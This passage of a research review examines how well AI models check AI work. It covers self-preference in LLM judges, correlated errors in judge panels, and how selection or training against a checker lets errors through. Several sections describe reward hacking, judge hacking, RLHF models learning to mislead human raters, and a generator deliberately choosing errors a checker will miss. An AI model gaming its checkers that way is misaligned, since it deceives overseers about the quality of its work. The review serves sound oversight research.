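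Some checkers accept more answers whichever model wrote them, and some generators make more convincing mistakes. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for both and estimated how much the odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when the generator and checker are the same model. All six checkers were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A checker that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at 8.53.

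The models were poor checkers in general. When they judged only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and nearly half of their verdicts were mistaken.

A smaller experiment used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, checkers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. But they also accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. Much of the preference therefore applies to their own answers in general, whether right or wrong. The average difference between the two figures, 7.1 points, was statistically significant, but the difference ranged from −7 to 26 points across the six checkers.

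A checker that just reworks the problem would produce this pattern, because it tends to reach its earlier answer again, right or wrong, and so accepts it. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first attempt, 79% of the wrong answers came back the same as the original error or compatible with it. Such a checker would accept the same wrong answer from another model just as readily. The odds ratios could therefore be well above 1 even if the checkers didn't favor answers because they were their own. Jin and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism.

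*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It gave a model wrong answers from elsewhere and found that the model's verdicts depended on how plausible the answers were, not just on whether the model had written them. The model then changed the answer 75% of the time when it was plausible, 93% when it was clearly wrong and 99% when it belonged to a different question. A model's own wrong answers usually seem plausible to it, or it would have given different ones.

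### Would the judge have chosen any wrong answer?

Many studies of self-preference have a judge model choose between its own answer and another model's, and count how often it picks its own when the other is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the judge did badly on these questions, so it may also struggle to tell which answer is better. It could then pick its own answer half the time just by guessing.

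They added a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is wrong, or worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that is also wrong or worse than the reference.
4. Measure the probability that the judge votes for this answer.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

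Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 pairs of answers. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Only about half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference for the other model's answer.

The control also changes which judges look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose design was one of the four, compared judges' votes for their own answers with the verdicts of three strong outside models. It measured self-preference at 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But a weak model's answers rarely deserve to win, so a weak judge that guesses will seem to favor itself heavily. With the control, on a set of everyday instructions, Roytburg and colleagues found essentially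 no self-preference in the smallest model, 9.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points in one with 32 billion.

Larger judges also showed more self-preference on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The table shows the average probability that a judge voted for a wrong answer.

| Judge | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
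| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

The 89.6% figure makes self-preference look smaller than it is in some of the more capable judges. It is an average, so judges that voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models' offset those that did so more often. For Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, about a third of the measured self-preference remains, but these estimates rest on only 50 and 58 questions because strong models get few questions wrong.

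Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that the control removes to uncertainty on hard questions. The control directly shows that the judge would have voted for another model's wrong answer about as often. The error gets through whether the judge was guessing or was confident in a mistake that both models made.

The medical study also compared wrong answers to the same questions, and its effects look much larger partly because of the unit used. An odds ratio of 8.53 looks large next to a remaining tenth, but the study's average excess of 17.6 points is close to what Roytburg and colleagues found for large judges on MMLU.

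The task also differed. Roytburg and colleagues' judges saw a better answer next to the wrong one, while the medical checkers saw a single answer and had to come up with any alternative themselves, which usually meant repeating their mistake. Other models' wrong answers may also have differed from the checker's own, which would make them easier to reject. Roytburg and colleagues reran their analysis on only the cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer, and got similar but less precise results. A similar test on the medical images would show how much of the effect comes from the answer itself.

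### Style, family and labels

Some models favor other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored as nearly equal. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. They compared this with how often it chose a given answer both times when both answers came from other models. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

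The baseline doesn't fully control for a judge's preference for a particular style. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would favor its own work whether or not it recognized the work as its own. The outside judges' scores also correlated with each other at only 0.66, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.

A judge may also favor other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four open model families in a design where no judge rated its own output. The Yi judge chose Yi's answers about half the time, while the other three judges chose them only 42% of the time. Comparing the Yi judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would miss this preference, because Yi's answers were weaker and the extra support brought them only to about even.

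Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family. Each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge. Judges also found their own family's text more predictable, on average giving each token about twice the probability they gave tokens in another family's text. Accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Answer order was a much larger problem, since swapping the two answers reversed the judges' choice in 55% of pairs.

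Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores, but there was no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the choices and how harshly each judge scored. This fits the idea that self-preference depends partly on how a text is written, although a list of story elements may also give a judge too little to recognize as its own.

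The researchers then told the judges who had made each choice, sometimes falsely. On a seven-point scale, work labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than work labeled as coming from "another language model", and the true author made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the scores for feasibility. Hiding the author's identity is an easy fix for this bias, but it wouldn't have helped in the medical study, where the identity was already hidden from the checkers.

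### When a model agrees with itself

A developer might want a model that applies the same standard when it writes and when it checks, because its verdicts would be easier to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency in ten models with tests built around 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. The model is consistent if it picks that answer.

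The more consistent models repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Going from chance-level to perfect consistency was associated with about three times the odds of repeating a mistake, with accuracy on medical exam questions held fixed.

The comparison covers only ten models. Within each model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it repeated the most mistakes. The result also depends heavily on a test of whether a model will write, and then endorse, a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that approves almost anything could look consistent on tests like this, and Mancoridis and Hitzig have not fully separated that tendency from consistency. Their study is evidence against choosing a model to check its own work on the grounds that its verdicts match its answers, but because of these limits it doesn't show that consistency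 causes mistakes.

### What a different judge can fix

If a model misses its own errors, an overseer might switch to another judge, but how much this helps depends on why the model misses them. In the MMLU results above, Qwen2.5 72B would vote for about 620 of every 1,000 of its own wrong answers. Another judge of equal ability would have no self-preference toward those answers, but it would still vote for about 427 of them if the same questions were equally hard for it and it treated the answers as Qwen treats other models' wrong answers. The switch would then prevent about 193 mistaken votes. For Qwen2.5 3B, it would prevent only about 28 out of 539.

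Catching the remaining errors requires a checker that is better at these questions, or a check that brings in new evidence. Training can improve the checker. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to check their own solutions and found that they also became much better at judging solutions from other models. This suggests that part of the weakness was a lack of skill at checking, which switching to an equally unskilled judge would not fix.

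Jin and colleagues tried the second approach without changing the model. Their method rechecks answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a finding is on the left or the right.
3. A fresh copy of the model looks at the image and answers the narrow question, without seeing either of the original answers.
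4. The model decides which original answer this observation supports, without knowing which one came first.
5. The first answer stands only if the observation supports it.

This lowered the average false acceptance rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The average of two measures, the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Jin and colleagues also had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-checking, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the new method it ended at 41.3%, so the checks no longer made the answers worse but hardly improved them.

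## Does adding more checkers help?

If one checker misses too many errors, an overseer could ask several and go with the majority. The mathematical case for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's *jury theorem*, published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be, but a larger panel does worse if p is below 1/2.

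For an odd number of voters k, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(k, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>k−i</sup>, summed over every i greater than k/2,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of k. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 98%.

These figures assume the voters make mistakes independently. If all nine voters always gave the same verdict, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. Language models fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement, because they share many of their mistakes.

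*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible wrong answers, the right answer can get the most votes even if each voter is right less than half the time, because the wrong votes are split among the others. Checkers that only accept or reject don't have this advantage, because their wrong votes all go to the same verdict.

### The effective number of checkers

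Score each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on the rest, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If k judges each have an error rate of e and their errors are independent, the variance of their average score is e(1 − e)/k. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. The panel's average is therefore as noisy as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. This is the *effective number of checkers*. With r = 0.25, three judges are worth 2 independent ones, nine are worth 3 and a hundred are worth 3.9.

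Dividing the top and bottom by k turns the formula into 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k). Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/k but never makes it zero, so the effective number stays below 1/r, which is 4 in this example.

The formula measures how much independent information a panel carries, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three judges each get 20 of 100 items wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 8. Then r is 0.25 and the effective number is 2. If all three judges are wrong on the same 8 items, the majority is wrong on 8. If each pair is wrong on a different 8, the majority is wrong on 24, which is more than the 20 each judge gets wrong alone.

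### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. Each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer.

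The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.56. Five of the judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average.

Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

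| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

To get the MNLI prediction, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty, then simulated judges that made these mistakes independently. Allowing for difficulty this way explained only 6.8% of the gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some items may be easy for people and hard for language models, so shared difficulty could explain more than 6.8% of the gap.

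The best single judge almost matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. But Kohli needed the right answers to know which judge was best, and it wasn't always the same one. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points below the panel, so a panel can still help an overseer who doesn't know which judge to trust.

More judges sometimes made the panel worse. On MNLI, dropping a single judge from the panel of nine raised the majority vote's accuracy in six of the nine cases, by up to 1.3 points. Keeping only the best judge from each model family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

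Other panels have had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, but the panel needed three times as many model calls. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted.

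*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) got a better result with a single model. It used three methods to classify speakers at council meetings, each giving the model different examples or context. The methods were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and the majority answer was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it.

### When every judge agrees

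Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that unanimous independent judges would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

Independent judges would also have been unanimous much less often. If nine independent judges are each right 68% of the time and all items are equally hard, they will all be right on only about 3% of items. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. If a panel disagrees much less often than this, its members may be making the same errors, although easy questions and unequal abilities also reduce disagreement.

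### What counts as an error when people disagree?

Kohli also estimated the effective number of independent judges in panels of ten people. It was 4.0 to 5.8 on the three sentence datasets, about twice the number for the panels of models. Kohli simulated the panels of people by drawing labels at random from those that people had given each item.

This comparison favors people, because their labels also determine the right answers. The most common human answer to an item always counts as right, so the largest group of people can never be wrong, as all nine models can. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, the models that read it correctly count as wrong.

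The definition also counts matters of opinion as errors. If 51 people answer "neutral" and 49 answer "contradiction", nine judges that answer "contradiction" are counted as making nine shared errors. Kohli chose the items so that a third of them had high human disagreement. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from this third and five from the third with the least disagreement. On average, 35% of people had given the same "wrong" answer as the judges on these 51 items.

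Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the dependence between judges, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

For contested items, it may be more useful to compare the panel's split with people's. Kohli measured the distance between the two sets of votes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance averaged 0.19 on the items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on those with the most. Some of this is noise, since nine votes can't closely match the proportions among 100 labels. But the result suggests that a panel's split is a poor guide to how divided people would be.

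### Can better vote-counting close the gap?

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes without knowing the right answers, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised it from 72.0% to 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. Weighting judges to cancel out correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

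There are theoretical reasons to expect a limit. In a model by Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, each judge's verdict depends on a hidden score that is partly its own and partly common to all judges. If each judge is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, a majority of infinitely many judges is wrong with probability

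Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Li and Hai collected votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. The hidden correlation between open models from different families averaged about 0.59. For judges that are right 80% of the time, this corresponds to an r of about 0.36. One such judge is wrong 20% of the time, and an unlimited number of them would still be wrong 14% of the time.

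Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that no way of combining the votes can beat this limit in a model of this kind, where every pair of judges is equally correlated.

But some other forms of dependence help. Suppose judges split evenly on good work but nearly all vote the same way on bad work, sometimes to accept and sometimes to reject. A majority vote would be useless, but the amount of agreement would show whether the work is good. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that in cases like this, a rule that uses the dependence approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows.

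Their method estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together under each possible right answer. It learns this from the votes alone, without true labels. They tested it with six judges on three tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
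| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli found with other methods. However, the table doesn't include the best single judge, which Kohli's panels failed to beat.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the quality of an answer from other features that sway many judges, such as its length. On six datasets where judges give numerical scores, this reduced the average error by 13% compared with majority voting, and by 27% on the best dataset. On six datasets with two possible verdicts, one version of the method beat majority voting every time. A second version did worse than majority voting on three of them, including one where its accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% for the majority. The second version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, so if length influences them all more, it could mistake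 length for quality.

Li and Hai changed the number of approvals needed to accept an item. With majority voting, the average loss from false acceptances and false rejections was 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the judges' error rates and the loss from each kind of mistake reduced this to 52.50, even when they treated the judges as independent. Allowing for dependence reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from setting a suitable threshold, which doesn't require knowing how the judges' errors are related.

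Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had less success in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They ranked items by how reliable the panel's agreement seemed, using one rule that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors and another that discounts a group of judges that share a weakness. Neither rule beat plain majority voting overall on eight sets of factual claims. They also trained a program to pick the best rule for each dataset using 100 trusted labels, and it picked majority voting all eight times.

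### Different checkers or better ones?

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models erred independently, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may improve a panel more than a more accurate one. They had 12 models judge proposed answers to medical questions. A panel of the five most accurate models was wrong 17.0% of the time. A panel of five built by adding, one at a time, the model that provided the most new information about the right answer was wrong 16.3% of the time.

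Putting too much weight on difference between models backfired. A rule that penalized models for repeating the panel's answers soon added two that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the error rate of the panels it chose leveled off at around 17.3%. The most accurate model alone was wrong about 17% of the time, and even the best panel of five lowered that by less than one percentage point.

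Hossain and colleagues compared panels of newer models on two datasets of paired responses. The strongest judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from three developers, but their errors on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.56. The mixed panel in the table combines these three with three Gemini models and the five open models.

| Panel | Dataset | Average judge's accuracy | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
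|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Mixed, 11 models | RewardBench | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |
| Five small open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Mixed, 11 models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three strongest judges had the lowest effective number and the most accurate majority. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where they were only slightly better than the open models, the mixed panel did best. These results fit the idea that difference matters more when the judges are similarly able. But with only 400 pairs in the first dataset and 300 in the second, the differences between the top panels could be due to chance.

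### A second reviewer

Reviewers that list errors don't need to vote, because an overseer can look at everything any of them finds. So an extra reviewer never reduces the number of errors found, though it may add false alarms. Its benefit depends on how many errors it finds that the others missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a reviewer helps, using 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work, each with five planted errors. The samples were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewers were three outside models and fresh sessions of Opus 4.6. In the main comparison, one Opus 4.6 review found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second Opus 4.6 review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%).

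The two models still tended to find the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, including 35 of the 56 that the first review had found. If the two sets of findings had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 errors in common and 96 in total.

The gain may also come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

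Song worked alone and used a single generator. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors using line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It could credit a reviewer who named the right line but the wrong problem. It also compared keywords with an answer key in Korean, while 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews found. Results varied between runs, with mixed pairs finding between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The main comparison used the best result for each type of pair.

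According to Song's logs, Claude also planted the errors, so the experiment could understate an outside reviewer's advantage in catching mistakes that Claude makes without noticing.

An outside reviewer can also be too weak to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three outside models, found 20% of the planted errors on average, or 24% when it saw only the work and not the original request. Fresh sessions of Claude, which also saw only the work, found 27%.

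We can use Song's averages to estimate roughly how many new errors each model would find beyond the 41 of 150 found by one same-model review. The overlap is the number of errors both reviewers found, divided by the number that at least one of them found.

| Second reviewer | Errors it finds | Overlap with same-model review | Estimated new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in a fresh session | 41 | 52% | 13 |
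| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 46% | 27 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash overlaps least with the first review, but it also finds the fewest errors that the review missed, because it finds so few overall. GPT-5.4 overlaps more and finds over twice as many of the missed errors. Low overlap is therefore not enough reason to choose a checker.

Song also added a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the pair that found 85 errors. It is a stronger model than Flash, but it found only two of the 65 errors the pair had missed.

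## What happens when the work is selected or trained to pass the check?

Suppose a checker catches 95% of one kind of error, type A, but only 5% of another, type B. Of every 1,000 errors the generator makes, 900 are type A and 100 are type B. The checker misses 45 type A errors and 95 type B errors, which together are 14% of the total.

The overseer then reruns the same checker on the work it accepted. About 92 of the remaining 140 errors (66%) get through, because 68% of the 140 are type B. If the 14% miss rate still held, only about 20 would. The checker is as good at catching each type as it was before, but its first pass removed most of the errors it could catch. (A program that always gives the same verdict on the same work would catch nothing the second time.) Keeping only answers that pass has the same effect, which limits how much resampling can help.

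Training can take this further. Suppose the generator starts out right half the time, the checker accepts all correct answers, and a developer trains the generator to imitate whatever the checker accepted. If each round of training exactly reproduces the accepted mix, the results are:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Type A errors | Type B errors | Answers that pass | Errors that the checker misses |
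|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 57% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 95.8% | 66% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.2% | 8.3% | 99.4% | 93% |

The generator improves a lot, so a rising false acceptance rate doesn't always mean training has done harm. But the checker now rejects only 0.6% of answers. An overseer who still believed the checker catches 86% of errors would conclude that 0.7% of answers are wrong, when 8.5% are.

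Accuracy can also fall. If the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, type B errors would pass more often than correct work, and further training would slowly replace correct answers with type B errors. All of this can happen even if the generator has no information that a checker exists.

An error can arise in three ways. *Honest errors* occur whether or not anyone checks the work. *Selected errors* are errors the check misses, which become more common when filtering or training favors work that passes. In *deliberate deception*, the generator chooses an error because it expects the checker to miss it.

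A false acceptance rate measured before any selection covers only honest errors. To cover selected errors, the overseer has to measure the rate again on the selected or trained output, and the new rate may become outdated if training continues. Neither measurement covers deliberate deception, because a deceptive generator could make only easily caught errors while the overseer is measuring.

### Reward models and human raters

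Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against each of the smaller models.

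The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the optimization consisted of picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the output from that of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before the score fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it still made good predictions at 60,000. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas may break down for models that can.

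Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against a stand-in for human judgment makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave 45 people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed accuracy. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

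These results are weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

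### Language-model judges as rewards

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics problems, using judges that were given each solution but not the right answer and did not change during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used a model as its own judge.

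| Study | Generator | Judge | False acceptance rate | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Zhou | Qwen3 4B | Itself | 65% → 91% | 21% → 20% |

Most of the errors the judge accepted were in fluent solutions. In one of Wang's examples, every step is right except the final sum. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter model for matching the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that model's earlier lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear progress with the answer key either.

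Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy reached 73.5 points. In a test with written reasoning, where the model's initial accuracy was 84%, the gap was only 8.6 points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the generator usually fails.

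Selection without training had a similar effect. Zhou had a judge choose among 16 programs for each coding problem. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests barely changed, but the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points.

More accurate judges are harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, with a judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel more often before training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

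The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, unlike in the example with types A and B. The weak judge accepted more mistakes of every kind.

Judges can also work well as rewards. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), training against a judge raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). In a developer's report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), training against a judge improved knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but the share of translations into English that were in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the original text.

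The strongest counterevidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, in which Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorized particular wrong answers instead of learning a general way to fool the judge.

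False rejections did spread to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former countries. The model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right, although it could still have answered most of them correctly.

Short factual answers may offer far fewer general ways of looking right than worked solutions do. Yue and Vance did find that a preference for longer answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. Unlike Wang, they also penalized models for moving far from their original behavior. So Yue and Vance's result is good evidence that selected errors don't always generalize, but it may not apply to longer work.

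### A checker that shares nothing with the model

A program that compares a model's answer with an answer key shares no training data or weights with the model, but its errors can still cluster. Xin (2026) studied such rule-based checkers in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* In the reinforcement learning method studied, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If the checker's errors are independent, one wrong verdict among eight does limited damage.

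Xin collected 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found that the checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. The formula for the effective number of checkers gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7, so eight answers carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

One likely reason is that answers to the same problem tend to have the same form. If a checker can't read a certain way of writing square roots, it may reject all eight answers to a problem. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots but about zero for answers with units.

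Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. If its errors are independent, it will almost never reject eight correct answers to the same problem. If its errors are perfectly clustered by problem, it will reject all eight on 10% of problems, and the model will learn nothing from the scores on those problems. Clustering also makes audits less informative. With Xin's correlation, an overseer who checks eight answers to each of 100 problems has the equivalent of 170 independent answers, not 800, so the margin of error is more than twice as wide as it would be if all the answers were independent.

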